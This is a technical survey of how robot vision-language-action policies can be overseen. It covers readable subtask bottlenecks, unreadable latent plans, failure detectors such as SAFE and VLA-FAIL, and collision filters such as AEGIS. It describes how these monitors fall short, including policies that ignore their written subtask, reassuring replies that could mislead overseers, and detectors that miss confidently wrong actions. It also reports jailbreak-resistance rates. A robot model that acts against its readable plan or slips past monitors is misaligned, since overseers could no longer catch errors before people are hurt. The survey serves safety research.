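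To train the upper model, Shi and colleagues cut recorded demonstrations into skills of one to three seconds and labelled each one. Another model then invented requests that could have led to each skill, such as "Can you get me something sweet?" for picking up a KitKat. ECoT's training data also came from working backward, but Gemini invented reasons for the movements. Shi and colleagues' data contains invented user requests instead, so the robot doesn't learn to make up explanations of its own behaviour.

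The researchers tested the system on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged whether each command fitted the request and the scene. *Hi Robot*'s accuracy averaged over 40% higher than GPT-4o's, with both generating commands for the same π0 policy. GPT-4o's commands sometimes were to pick up another object when the gripper was already full, and one was "pick up bermuda triangle". Anyone reading the commands would have noticed that something was wrong.

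A version of π0 with the same invented requests in its training data, but no upper model, often cleared the whole table when the user wanted only some of the items removed. This version wrote no commands, so the evaluator had to guess from the arm's movements what it was trying to do. An overseer would also have to guess, and could do so only after the arm started moving.

How useful it is to read the commands depends on how reliably the lower policy carries them out. When a human expert typed the commands, π0 carried them out almost flawlessly, so most of the remaining failures began with the choice of command, which an overseer can read. In SayCan's drawer tasks, by contrast, the plans were correct but the arm couldn't carry them out.

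In *Hi Robot*, the upper model can write a spoken reply to the user together with its command. Software plays the reply aloud and deletes it before passing the command to π0, the network that moves the arm. A reassuring reply such as "I'll keep away from your hand" could therefore mislead an overseer, because it would never reach π0. The overseer's screen should show the command regardless of what the robot says.

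The user's conditions can disappear in the same way. The commands to π0 never mention the pickle allergy, so the sandwich is safe only if none of them calls for pickles. This arrangement works for restrictions on which objects to use, but less well for restrictions on how to move. If someone says "put the knife away, but keep clear of my hand", the upper model may shorten this to "pick up the knife", and π0 then receives no instruction about the hand.

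### The text bottleneck in π0.5

π0.5 does both jobs with one network. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a model that first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates an action chunk. With $o$ for the camera images and the robot's joint readings, $\ell$ for the user's request, $\hat{\ell}$ for the subtask and $A$ for the chunk, the two stages are

$$\pi_\theta(A, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi_\theta(A \mid o, \hat{\ell})\;\pi_\theta(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell).$$

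The request $\ell$ appears only in the factor that chooses the subtask $\hat{\ell}$. The paper states that the actions depend on $\hat{\ell}$ and not on $\ell$, so the subtask text is a bottleneck between the request and the actions. ECoT, MolmoAct and DeepThinkVLA have no such bottleneck, because the request remains available when the model chooses an action.

Because of the bottleneck, a program that checks every subtask is guaranteed to check all the language that reaches the arm. Suppose two users make different requests in the same scene, and both lead to the subtask "pick up the knife". The possible movements and their probabilities are then identical. If one user wants to threaten somebody with the knife, that purpose can't affect the movement until it appears in a later subtask, such as "hold the knife near the person".

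But the equation doesn't guarantee that the arm uses the subtask. A policy in which

$$\pi_\theta(A \mid o, \hat{\ell}) = \pi_\theta(A \mid o)$$

for every subtask would also satisfy it. Such a policy would look at the table and do whatever people usually did at similar tables in its training data. The subtask could say "pick up the knife" while the arm went for the phone.

In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the layout alone was almost enough to identify the usual target, and π0.5 mostly kept reaching for that object after the instruction named a new one. The tests changed the instruction rather than a subtask the model had written, but π0.5 takes in both the same way, so it could ignore a subtask for the same reason. The bottleneck removes all other text, but the images can still influence the movement more than the text that remains.

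More varied training probably helps robots follow commands. Black and colleagues collected about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes. In unfamiliar rooms, the robot picked up the object named in a command more often as the number of training locations rose. A likely reason is that a counter's layout predicts the target poorly when training covers many different counters, so the model has to use the words in the command.

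The bottleneck also depends on how engineers run the model. Black and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing subtasks or doing without them. The full π0.5 did best, followed by a version that wrote no subtasks when it ran and sent the user's request directly to the part that generates movement. This second version did better than one in which a human expert chose the subtasks. A version trained without subtasks did much worse. As with ECoT-Lite, much of the benefit came from learning to write the text, so a developer could switch off the readable line to save time and lose fairly little performance.

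π0.5 put dishes in sinks and clothes in laundry baskets in three homes that weren't in its training data. The tasks took about two to five minutes. The model sometimes opens and closes a drawer repeatedly while putting things away, and an overseer would see this mistake in the subtasks. They would not see motion errors there. The model sends targets to the arms and wheels 50 times a second, and simple controllers follow them with no collision detection.

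A bottleneck can even work against safety, as the camera setup shows. The robots have four cameras. π0.5 uses all of them to choose a subtask, but only the forward camera and the two on the wrists to generate movement. If a child walks up behind the robot, information about the child can reach the part that moves the wheels only through the subtask, and a subtask like "pick up the plate" contains none.

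### π0.7: words, a picture and a speed

Physical Intelligence has since added two models to the series. It announced π\*0.6, which improves through practice on real tasks, in November 2025, and π0.7 followed in April 2026. In π0.7, words are only part of the lower level's input. A diagram from the company shows an upper policy that turns the task into a subtask, and a world model (a network that predicts images) that turns the subtask into a picture of the desired result. The prompt can also specify the quality and speed of the movement.

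According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, quality labels let developers keep failed or slow attempts in the training data instead of throwing them away. When the robot is working, they use the labels to request a good attempt. The labels are worth checking because the model has also learned from bad attempts. Setting a label for slow movement does not guarantee that the learned policy will move slowly, so a hard speed limit would have to come from separate software.

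The picture could help an overseer more than the subtask does. "Put the knife away" is vague, but a picture of the knife lying next to the person's hand would reveal a goal error, though not the path the knife takes to get there. The picture can also contradict the subtask, and an overseer who reads only the subtask would miss that. With three kinds of input, developers need to test separately how much each one affects the arm.

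People can also coach π0.7 through an unfamiliar task, one spoken step at a time, and use these sessions to train an upper policy that does the task without a coach. During coaching, a person chooses each step before the arm starts it. After the upper policy takes over, the steps are still readable, but people have to choose to keep reading them. Ai and colleagues tested the model on following language, combining familiar skills into new tasks, speed and dexterity.

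### Gemini Robotics: a planner that calls the VLA

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, uses two separate models. An "embodied reasoning" (ER) model plans the task, and a VLA carries out the steps. Google DeepMind (2025) built both on its general Gemini models and trained them further on different data.

The VLA in version 1.5 can also write its own thoughts before it moves, so an overseer can read both the planner's step and the VLA's thoughts about how to do it. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* presents these thoughts as a way to make the robot's decisions more transparent, but the tests on DeepThinkVLA showed that a readable trace may only partly influence the arm. The planner's step is a better place to intervene, since software can withhold it from the VLA.

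Gemini Robotics 2 appeared on July 30, 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a VLA that can control a whole humanoid, a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself, and a planner called Gemini Robotics ER 2. The planner monitors the room, chooses steps, passes them to the VLA and tracks progress. Tasks can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

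In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) explain that a developer registers the VLA, or a function such as "navigate to the kitchen", as a tool that the planner can call. Google DeepMind's official description of the planner, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists text as its only output. Every step the planner sends to the VLA therefore exists as text, which the developer can log, test against rules or hold back. A checker like RoboGuard would be well suited to testing these steps.

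The planner can also choose the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one. Google did this to avoid pauses between steps, but it could also give an overseer a few seconds of warning if the software displays the next step before sending it.

In November 2026, Google announced version 2.5, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as the company's most capable VLA. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that the platform still uses one model to plan and another to produce movement commands. It runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay to each command. In a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz factories, described in Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), a humanoid picked metal brackets out of boxes and arranged them on trays with 96% success.

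### Judging progress and stopping for people

A planner has to detect when a step is finished. If it wrongly classifies the drawer as open, it will send "put the knife in the drawer" too early. The command looks reasonable on a screen, so an overseer who isn't watching the drawer will approve it.

Hansen and Xu report two tests of this ability. In one, ER 2 sorted frames from videos of tasks into five levels of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100%. It chose the right level 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. In the other, it had to find the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was right 91.3% of the time, with an average error of 0.96 seconds.

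An error of one second is harmless when a robot is tidying away socks. But if its gripper is holding a knife and moving at 25 centimetres per second (a modest speed chosen for illustration), the knife travels about 25 centimetres in that time. ER 2 also makes these judgments while the robot is moving or after it has finished, so it can only notice a bad movement and react, whereas SEAL could reject the movement before the robot made it.

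Hansen and Xu found that ER 2 stops a humanoid when someone comes near and resumes work only once the area is clear. Google also introduced a test called ASIMOV-Agentic. Parada says it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls to the VLA, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Jang and colleagues' tests with impossible requests showed why end-to-end policies need checks like these.

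Version 2.5 adds a method that reviews the robot's reasoning during a task to avoid hazards. According to Infobae, this increased the share of tasks completed safely by 33% when obstacles were nearby and by 43% when people were nearby. These increases are encouraging but hard to interpret without the starting rates. Going from 30% to 43% and from 65% to 93% are both relative gains of about 43%, but only the second would make the robot safe enough to stand next to.

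Google also tested whether users could get the robot to do something dangerous by disguising the request. On its new ASIMOV-Jailbreak test, Infobae reports a resistance rate of 99.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions in version 2.5, and 82% for ER 2. UA.News reports 98.8% and 73.5%, on a set of 1,500 prompts. The two reports may use different measures. At UA.News's rates, 18 attacks would have succeeded against Argon and about 400 against ER 2. This is a strong argument for having a large language model above the VLA, because it can refuse a request before any part of the robot moves.

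The planner still does not replace physical safeguards. The official description of ER 2 forbids its use in safety-critical work, where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Google's safety framework treats physical safety, operating rules and judgment about meaning as separate layers, each with gaps that the others should cover.

### Helix and GR00T N1: layers joined by latents

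A design can have two layers without giving an overseer anything to read. One example is Helix, which the humanoid robot maker Figure introduced in February 2025. Its upper layer, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, processes the images and the request seven to nine times a second. It passes a latent vector instead of text to a much smaller network, which combines the vector with the latest images and produces 200 commands a second.

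NVIDIA's GR00T N1, from March 2025, has a similar division. A vision-language model runs about ten times a second, and a second network uses that model's internal activity to generate 120 movement commands a second. The GR00T N1.7 policies that Jiang and Jang tested belong to the same family.

Engineers often describe these parts as a slow, deliberate system and a fast, automatic one, as *Hi Robot* does with its two models. The comparison is misleading for oversight because the slow part's output isn't always readable. It is a sentence in *Hi Robot* but a vector, or list of numbers, in Helix. Developers trained Helix's two parts together, and nothing in that training requires the numbers to correspond to words. "Pick up the knife" and "hand the knife to the person" may lead to different vectors, but an overseer can't tell which is which by looking at them.

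GR00T N1 is closer to the original π0, which has an action expert, than to *Hi Robot*. Calling its two networks "systems" doesn't add a point where someone can inspect the plan.

Using a latent vector saves the robot the time it would spend writing tokens, and the vector can carry details that a short sentence leaves out, such as exactly where to grip a bag. Developers who also want a readable step can add a text planner on top, since Helix and GR00T N1 both accept instructions in words. An overseer could then check the planner's steps, but not what the latent adds to them.

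They could also train a decoder to translate the latent into words, but the words could be as misleading as the output of Jiang and colleagues' probes on GR00T N1.7.

### Comparing the designs under the same conditions

These systems differ in their networks, training data and robots, so it is hard to tell from them whether splitting a policy makes a robot work better. In *VLA-OS*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore built several designs around the same vision-language model, which contained a 0.5-billion-parameter language model. An action-only policy produced movements without a plan. An integrated policy learned to plan and move with one model. A hierarchical policy used separate networks for planning and movement.

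They also varied the form of the plan, which could be text similar to an ECoT trace, visual marks such as object boxes and the gripper's path, or a goal image showing the scene a short time later. The table shows success rates on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated tasks. The action-only policy succeeded 66.0% of the time.

| Form of the plan | Integrated, plans only in training | Integrated, plans before acting | Hierarchical |
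|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 68.0% | 60.5% | 63.5% |
| Visual marks | 71.0% | 52.5% | 69.0% |
| Goal image | 72.5% | 67.5% | 71.7% |
| All of these | 71.7% | 50.7% | 74.2% |

The paper concludes that hierarchical designs perform as well as the others or better. The 74.2% result supports this, but that policy used language, visual marks and goal images together. With language alone, the hierarchical policy scored 2.5 points lower than the policy with no plan. That difference could be chance, but it gives a developer no performance reason to choose a written plan.

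These policies learned from only 500 demonstrations, without earlier training on robot data. π0.5 learned from far more data and performed best when it wrote out its subtasks, so the result for language may not hold for larger models.

On other tests, both kinds of planning usually helped. A real robot folding cloth and straightening rope succeeded 28.5% of the time without planning, 35.4% with the integrated policy and 33.6% with the hierarchical one. On simulated tasks with two arms, the success rates were 21%, 28% and 29%. Gao and colleagues say the hierarchical design generalised best, based on a test that changed colours, lighting, camera positions and other conditions. It succeeded 7.4% of the time, compared with 6.1% without planning. All the policies failed more than nine times out of ten on this test, so it is very weak evidence for deploying any of them in an unfamiliar kitchen.

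Gao and colleagues also separated mistakes in planning from mistakes in movement. They moved the simulated robot to the start of each subtask and checked the plan, then gave the movement network a correct plan and checked the result. The hierarchical policy's language plans were right 81% of the time. Given a correct plan, the robot completed the subtask 84% of the time when the plan was in language, 93% when it used visual marks and 90% when it used goal images. They write that movement was consistently the harder part, but with language, planning scored slightly lower than movement.

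The hierarchical policy also took longer to train and run with language plans than with goal images. Multiplying the number of training steps by the time per step gives about 33 hours of training with language plans and seven hours with goal images, on eight data-centre graphics cards. At run time, the language version took 1.92 seconds and the goal-image version 0.09 seconds. A developer who looked only at these results would replace the words with pictures. An overseer could still check a picture of a knife in a drawer, but rule checkers that read text could not.

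The hierarchical policy in *VLA-OS* has no text bottleneck, because its movement network also receives the user's instruction. Gao and colleagues consider this a strength. In one example, the hierarchical policy recovered from small errors in its plan, while an integrated policy with the same errors failed. But a robot that can correct a bad plan by using the instruction may also undo a correction that an overseer makes to the plan.

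Both planning designs also forgot old tasks faster than the action-only policy when learning ten tasks in sequence. A developer who teaches a robot something new should therefore retest whether it still follows the old steps.

### The knife and the drawer in a text-passing design

Suppose a robot like *Hi Robot* has to put a knife in the drawer while a person rests a hand on the table. The upper model writes "open the drawer", then "pick up the knife". A rule checker reads each command before the lower model, π0, receives it.

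With the knife in the gripper, the upper model now writes "hand the knife to the person". The checker blocks the command before it reaches π0. Without a written step, the error would be visible only as the arm swung toward the person. The checker could also have stopped "pick up the phone", or "pick up the knife" while the drawer was still closed.

The software should then hold the motors in place until the upper model produces an acceptable step or a person takes over. It should not send π0 an empty command, because π0.5 usually carried out some task even when its instruction was empty.

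A person, rather than a program, could approve the steps. *Hi Robot* generates a command every second, which is too fast for careful reading, but most commands will repeat the previous one. If the person has to approve a command only when its wording changes, the whole task needs about four approvals, which would add 12 seconds at three seconds each.

The text offers no protection while the robot is carrying out a step. The upper model receives a new image of the scene once a second, and π0 carries out 50 motor commands in between. Suppose the overseer approves "put the knife in the drawer" and the person then reaches into the drawer. The upper model could take a second to produce a new instruction, and π0 may finish up to half a second of movement it has already generated before following it. At 25 centimetres per second, the knife would travel almost 40 centimetres in that time. π0 also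 receives images of the hand and might avoid it, but the approved instruction doesn't require it to.

The wording of a step matters as much as its duration. If the user asks the robot to tidy the table, the upper model may pass on "tidy the table" unchanged. Shi and colleagues note that a system can do this whenever the lower policy already knows the task. The overseer then learns nothing beyond the request, and can't tell whether the robot will take the knife or the phone first, whether it will throw away a paper that the person still needs, or where it will put the knife. A single coarse step would hide every choice that π0's planner wrote out separately when it cleared a table.

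A checker could reject any step that doesn't name an object and ask the upper model for a more specific one. Whether the model can write one depends on its training. Black and colleagues had people label the recordings with short subtasks such as "pick up the plate", and π0.5 learned to write steps at that level of detail. If the labels had been broader, such as "tidy the table", it would have learned to write broader steps.

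## SAFE and safety filters: monitors that read actions and internal states

Some monitors don't need words from the policy, so they still work when its written steps are vague, such as "tidy the table", or missing. A failure detector reads the policy's internal activity or its action chunks and raises an alarm when a run seems to be going wrong. A safety filter checks each motor command against a physical limit, such as a minimum distance from a person's hand, and changes any command that would break it. Engineers can add either to a finished policy without retraining it.

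### How SAFE scores a run

*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector of the same name, which its developers tested on OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. They recorded the vectors that each policy computes just before it outputs an action, and plotted them in two dimensions. When π0-FAST failed at a simulated LIBERO task, its vectors moved into the same region of the plot, whatever the task. In one run, the vectors stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot.

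SAFE turns the vectors into a score. At each timestep, a small network $g$ reads the policy's vector $e$, and a function $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. One version of SAFE adds up the results so far:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big).$$

The developers trained the network on successful and failed runs so that the score would rise quickly in failures and slowly in successes. They labelled each run only by whether the robot had completed its task, so they didn't have to mark when each failure began. The detector adds less than a millisecond per step. Methods that compare several possible actions are slower, because π0 takes about one and a half times as long to generate ten actions as one.

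Because of these labels, SAFE's score also predicts only whether the robot will fail at its task, not whether it will hurt someone. For example, one of the developers' 13 tasks for a real arm was to pick up a knife and put it on a plate. If the arm had cut someone's hand on the way to the plate, the run would still have counted as a success.

### Setting the alarm threshold

SAFE sets its threshold by conformal prediction, a method that uses past runs to limit the rate of false alarms. Suppose an engineer collects 99 successful runs and wants the alarm to go off in at most 5% of future successful runs. In the simplest version, she notes the highest score in each run and sorts the 99 values from smallest to largest. With $n$ runs and a false-alarm target of $\alpha$, the threshold is the value at position

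$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.95 \rceil = 95.$$

If a new successful run resembles the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The run sets off the alarm only if its score ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. SAFE's own threshold changes during a run because the score accumulates, but the reasoning is much the same.

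The calculation depends on the new run resembling the old ones, an assumption that statisticians call exchangeability. A new camera position, room or task can violate this assumption. SAFE is meant to detect failures on new tasks, so its developers set the threshold on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the target on two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three.

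Even when the assumption holds, the method limits only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would meet the 5% target. The target also does not mean that an alarm is 95% likely to be right, although *SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring failure with "nominal confidence" of $1-\alpha$. Suppose that 10 of 100 hypothetical runs fail and the detector catches six of them. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it will also go off in about 4.5 of the 90 successful runs, so more than four in ten alarms will be false.

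### Accuracy and warning time on new tasks

To measure how well the score separates failures from successes without fixing a threshold, the developers calculated the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows the results for the version of SAFE described above.

| Policy and setting | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
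|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 72.7% | 73.5% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 90.1% | 80.4% |
| π0, LIBERO | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| Reproduction of π0, SimplerEnv simulator | 89.5% | 84.8% |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 86.8% | 64.2% |

In simulation, SAFE averaged 78% on new tasks, about four points better than the best alternative. The result in the last row is much weaker, and it matters most for anyone who wants to use the detector in a kitchen. On the real arm, the plotted vectors for failures and successes also overlapped. The developers suspect that their real tasks varied so much that the failures had little in common.

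SAFE often raised its alarm before a person watching the video thought somebody should step in. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, it flagged 40% of the failures after only the first timestep. The robot has hardly moved by then, so the detector must be responding to something about the starting scene or the task. Such a warning could be very useful, because an operator could decline to start the run, but these early alarms don't show that SAFE can detect a mistake as it happens.

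The comparison with people also favours SAFE somewhat, because the annotators waited a few seconds or a few attempts before marking a failure when a robot froze or kept missing an object. If a run looked fine but ran out of time, they marked the failure at the very end.

### VLA-FAIL and other detectors from 2026

SAFE needs recordings of failures, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that doesn't need them. It raises an alarm if either of two signals exceeds its threshold.

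One signal measures how unusual the policy's internal activity is. If $f$ is the current activity, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the average and the spread of the activity on the training data, the distance is

$$D^2 = (f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu).$$

Dividing by the spread gives more weight to deviations in directions where the activity normally varies little. The detector computes this value separately for each action in the chunk and uses the largest.

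The other signal compares successive action chunks. π0, for example, carries out only part of each chunk before it predicts again, so it predicts the actions for some moments twice. When the policy is working well, the two predictions are usually similar. Seligmann and colleagues measure the disagreement relative to how far the arm is moving, because a one-centimetre error matters more in a slow, precise movement. They also average the disagreement over time, since a single change of course may be harmless.

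The whole detector adds 1 to 3 milliseconds to each run of the policy. On a real task with blocks, it caught 82% of π0.5's failures. It also caught 52% of the failures of X-VLA, a smaller policy, with no false alarms. Both results used thresholds set with only 20 successful runs. By the conformal rule above, a 5% target with 20 runs sets the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores. As Seligmann and colleagues point out, one odd calibration run can therefore make the detector miss many failures. Using two detectors, each with a 5% target, can also raise the combined false-alarm rate to as much as 10%.

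Seligmann and colleagues say VLA-FAIL can miss a policy that confidently ignores its instruction, because the activity looks familiar and the chunks agree. Jiang and colleagues saw π0.5 behave roughly this way when it kept reaching for the usual grocery item after they had named another one.

*SAFECAST* (2026) trains and calibrates detectors on deliberately altered scenes so that they work better when conditions change. *FailureSpot* (2026) tries to locate the moment when a run goes wrong, which would help an engineer who has only a video and a list of motor commands. It sets its threshold on three LIBERO tasks and tests it on seven others. Yang and Mokalla, in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained probes to read the direction of the next movement from π0.5's internal activity. Of the signals they tried, the probes' confidence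 best indicated failure. However, they computed it over whole episodes, so the result doesn't show how early a warning would come.

### How a safety filter limits a movement

A failure detector can only raise an alarm, after which a person or another program has to act. A safety filter changes the command itself. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number $h$ that is positive when the robot is safely within a limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter requires that

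$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ is a gain that the engineer chooses. The robot may approach the limit, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

Suppose a knife must stay at least 0.20 metres from a person's hand. With $d$ for the distance between them, $h = d - 0.20$. If the blade is 0.30 metres away and the gain is 2 per second, then

$$\dot h \ge -2 \times (0.30 - 0.20) = -0.20 \text{ metres per second}.$$

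The blade may therefore approach the hand at no more than 0.2 metres per second. At 0.25 metres from the hand, the limit falls to 0.1 metres per second, and at 0.20 metres the blade may not come any closer.

The filter then chooses the permitted command $u$ that is nearest to the policy's command $u_{\text{VLA}}$:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u}\, \lVert u - u_{\text{VLA}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\gamma h.$$

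If the policy commands the knife to move toward the hand at 0.25 metres per second and sideways at 0.10, the filter reduces the speed toward the hand to 0.20 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. Most commands pass through unchanged because they are far from any limit.

If the hand is moving toward the blade at 0.3 metres per second, the knife has to retreat at 0.1 metres per second to satisfy the same condition. A filter that treats the hand as a fixed obstacle would not require this retreat.

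### AEGIS: fewer collisions, but still many

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this kind called AEGIS and tested it on π0.5. A vision-language model uses the instruction and an image of the scene to identify the single obstacle most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton". Other software finds that object in the image and uses depth cameras to fit an ellipsoid around it. A second ellipsoid surrounds the gripper, and $h$ is based on the distance between the two.

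The standard LIBERO tasks involve few collisions, so Hu and colleagues added obstacles to 16 of the tasks, either near the target or in the arm's path. The table shows the results of 1,600 runs, 400 in each part.

| Part of LIBERO | No collision, π0.5 | No collision, with AEGIS | Success, π0.5 | Success, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
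| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

This is a big improvement, and it added only 0.356 milliseconds per step. Safety and success often went together, because a carton that the robot knocks over may land on top of its target.

The robot still hit something in nearly a third of the runs, even though Hu and colleagues prove that the filter prevents collisions. Their proof assumes that the software has found the right obstacle and that both ellipsoids are large enough, but the vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, or the other software misplaced it or underestimated its size. The proof also covers only the gripper, so the robot's elbow could still hit something. A long knife would be a problem too, because the blade might stick out of the gripper's fixed-size ellipsoid.

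The filter lowered success on the long tasks. Hu and colleagues observed that it could push the arm into positions rare in the training data, such as unusually high above the table, where π0.5 behaved erratically. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) proposes training on more varied demonstrations so that the policy can continue from such positions. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) extends the filter to several parts of the arm and to moving hazards, but a person or another system still has to specify which object is the hazard.

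### Predicting the result of a movement

A barrier function covers only the next moment. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) describe a system that predicts up to two seconds ahead. It generates 16 candidate movements, some from a VLA and others from ordinary planning software. A learned world model estimates whether each would make progress, hit something or leave the robot stuck.

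Separately, eight fixed checks reject candidates that would break a known limit. These include checks on collisions, joint limits, speed and whether the robot could still brake safely afterwards. The robot carries out the best-ranked candidate that passes. If none does, it stops, backs up, tries new candidates or calls a person.

Zhong and colleagues ran 600 simulated episodes of long LIBERO tasks with each setup:

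| Setup | Task completed | Collision | Robot stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Fixed checks | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| Learned predictions | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| Both | 62% | 3% | 9% |

The fixed checks account for nearly all the reduction in collisions. The predictions mostly helped the robot finish its task without getting stuck. Zhong and colleagues say that any guarantee comes only from the fixed checks. In a separate test, the world model missed about 14% of collisions.

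On the robot's own computer, a full decision took 590 milliseconds, while the fixed checks took 14. A knife moving at 25 centimetres per second travels about 15 centimetres in 590 milliseconds and less than half a centimetre in 14. This difference is another reason the system runs the checks on every command and uses the predictions whenever they are ready.

Better predictions would prevent some unsafe episodes, but not all. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a look-ahead filter with an exact simulator in place of a learned world model. The share of safe episodes rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across all eight combinations of policy and benchmark. In one combination it rose from 40.4% to 63.4%, so more than a third of episodes were still unsafe even with exact predictions, which a robot in a real kitchen could not get.

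### Looking for readable features inside OpenVLA and π0.5

If researchers could read a policy's aim from its internal activity, an overseer might recover some of the information a written plan used to provide. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which Jiang and colleagues used to find object names. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues used similar tools to look for information about movement. They read it accurately in π0.5 but poorly in OpenVLA, so a monitor that works on one policy may fail on another. They could also steer π0.5 with small linear changes to its internal activity.

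Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, matched individual neurons in OpenVLA to the words they make more likely, such as words for "fast" and "slow", and then forced groups of these neurons to stay active. The gripper moved about 28% further on average with the "fast" group active than with the "slow" group. This is striking because OpenVLA's robot training never taught it what those words mean for an arm. But the result is an average difference in movement, so it doesn't show that the method can keep the arm below a set speed.

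Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find such features automatically. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts a vector of internal activity into a list of feature values, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can name. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for features that change at important moments in a task, such as a grasp or a release.

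Jin and colleagues first tested whether the features captured what each policy needs by running it on the rebuilt vectors instead of the originals. π0.5 still succeeded more than 95% of the time. OpenVLA's success fell from 68.0% to 0% at one middle layer, so the features there missed something the policy needs, even though the rebuilt vectors matched 99.9% of the variation in the originals. Jin and colleagues think that small errors push OpenVLA into the wrong action tokens, and that the mistakes add up until the arm stalls.

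They then changed single features and left the rest of the activity intact. In OpenVLA, this measurably lowered the success rate. In π0.5, changes to the vision-language part had hardly any effect, but changing nearly any feature that their rankings selected in the action expert, the part that generates movement, made the policy collapse. This shows that the features matter, but breaking a policy is much easier than correcting it. Jin and colleagues say that their edits can't cleanly isolate causes. Their method also uses only the gripper's path to find important moments, so it could miss a switch from one object to another that leaves the path unchanged.

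Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested whether a policy's internal activity represents an object or just a place. They recorded the activity during one task and inserted it while the policy was running with a different scene and instruction. If the activity represented "pick up the cup", the arm should have moved to the cup in the new scene, but π0.5 repeated the path from the first task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. In tests on a physical arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 runs, the gripper went to the old position and closed on empty air or picked up whatever was there.

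The experiment replaced activity in the last layers before the motor output, so the output had little chance to change afterwards. This makes the 99.6% figure less surprising. Ordinary runs offer better evidence. When Grant and colleagues moved a basket five centimetres, a policy trained to put soup in it put the soup on the floor.

An overseer should therefore be careful with the names researchers give to features. If the knife always lay on the left in training, a feature labelled "knife" may represent "reach to the left", in which case it would stay active when the phone was on the left instead.

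### The knife and the phone

If the robot in the knife task picks up the knife and swings it toward the person's hand, a filter that has located the knife and the hand can slow the blade and keep it at a distance. The filter doesn't need the user's instruction to do this, and it catches a motion error that a written plan would usually not show.

If the robot reaches for the phone instead, but the arm touches nothing on the way and stays within every speed limit, the filter passes each command. VLA-FAIL would probably raise no alarm either, because the activity would be familiar and the chunks consistent. SAFE might raise one if its training failures included similar mistakes, but the failures its developers show are mostly missed grasps, dropped objects, and arms that freeze or become unstable. None of these monitors checks whether the object is the one the user asked for, as a person reading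 a plan could.

A safety filter only partly handles a forbidden step. If the robot tries to hand the knife to the person, the filter stops the blade 20 centimetres from the hand. That prevents the injury, but the robot is still holding a knife in front of somebody and may keep trying. The same filter would also stop the robot from handing over a phone, which is harmless. To allow the phone and block the knife, the filter needs information about what the gripper is holding.

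Even a filter that only prevents collisions needs some information about the task. If the robot has to pick up a knife, the gripper must touch it, so the filter can't treat the knife as an obstacle. AEGIS uses its vision-language model to determine which objects are obstacles. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) instead reads an attention signal inside the policy that shows which object the policy is heading for. A filter running 20 times a second then treats everything else as an obstacle. If the policy heads for the phone instead of the knife, this filter will help it reach the phone safely. But software could also show the target to an overseer, or compare it with the instruction before the gripper arrives, which would give some of the warning that a written step used to give.

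### A vision-language model that watches the scene

A vision-language model could supply the missing meaning by periodically comparing the camera image with the request and stopping the arm if the robot is going for the wrong thing. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding such a model to VLA-FAIL for this reason. Because this check is based on what the robot does, a correct written plan wouldn't hide the error if the policy then took the phone.

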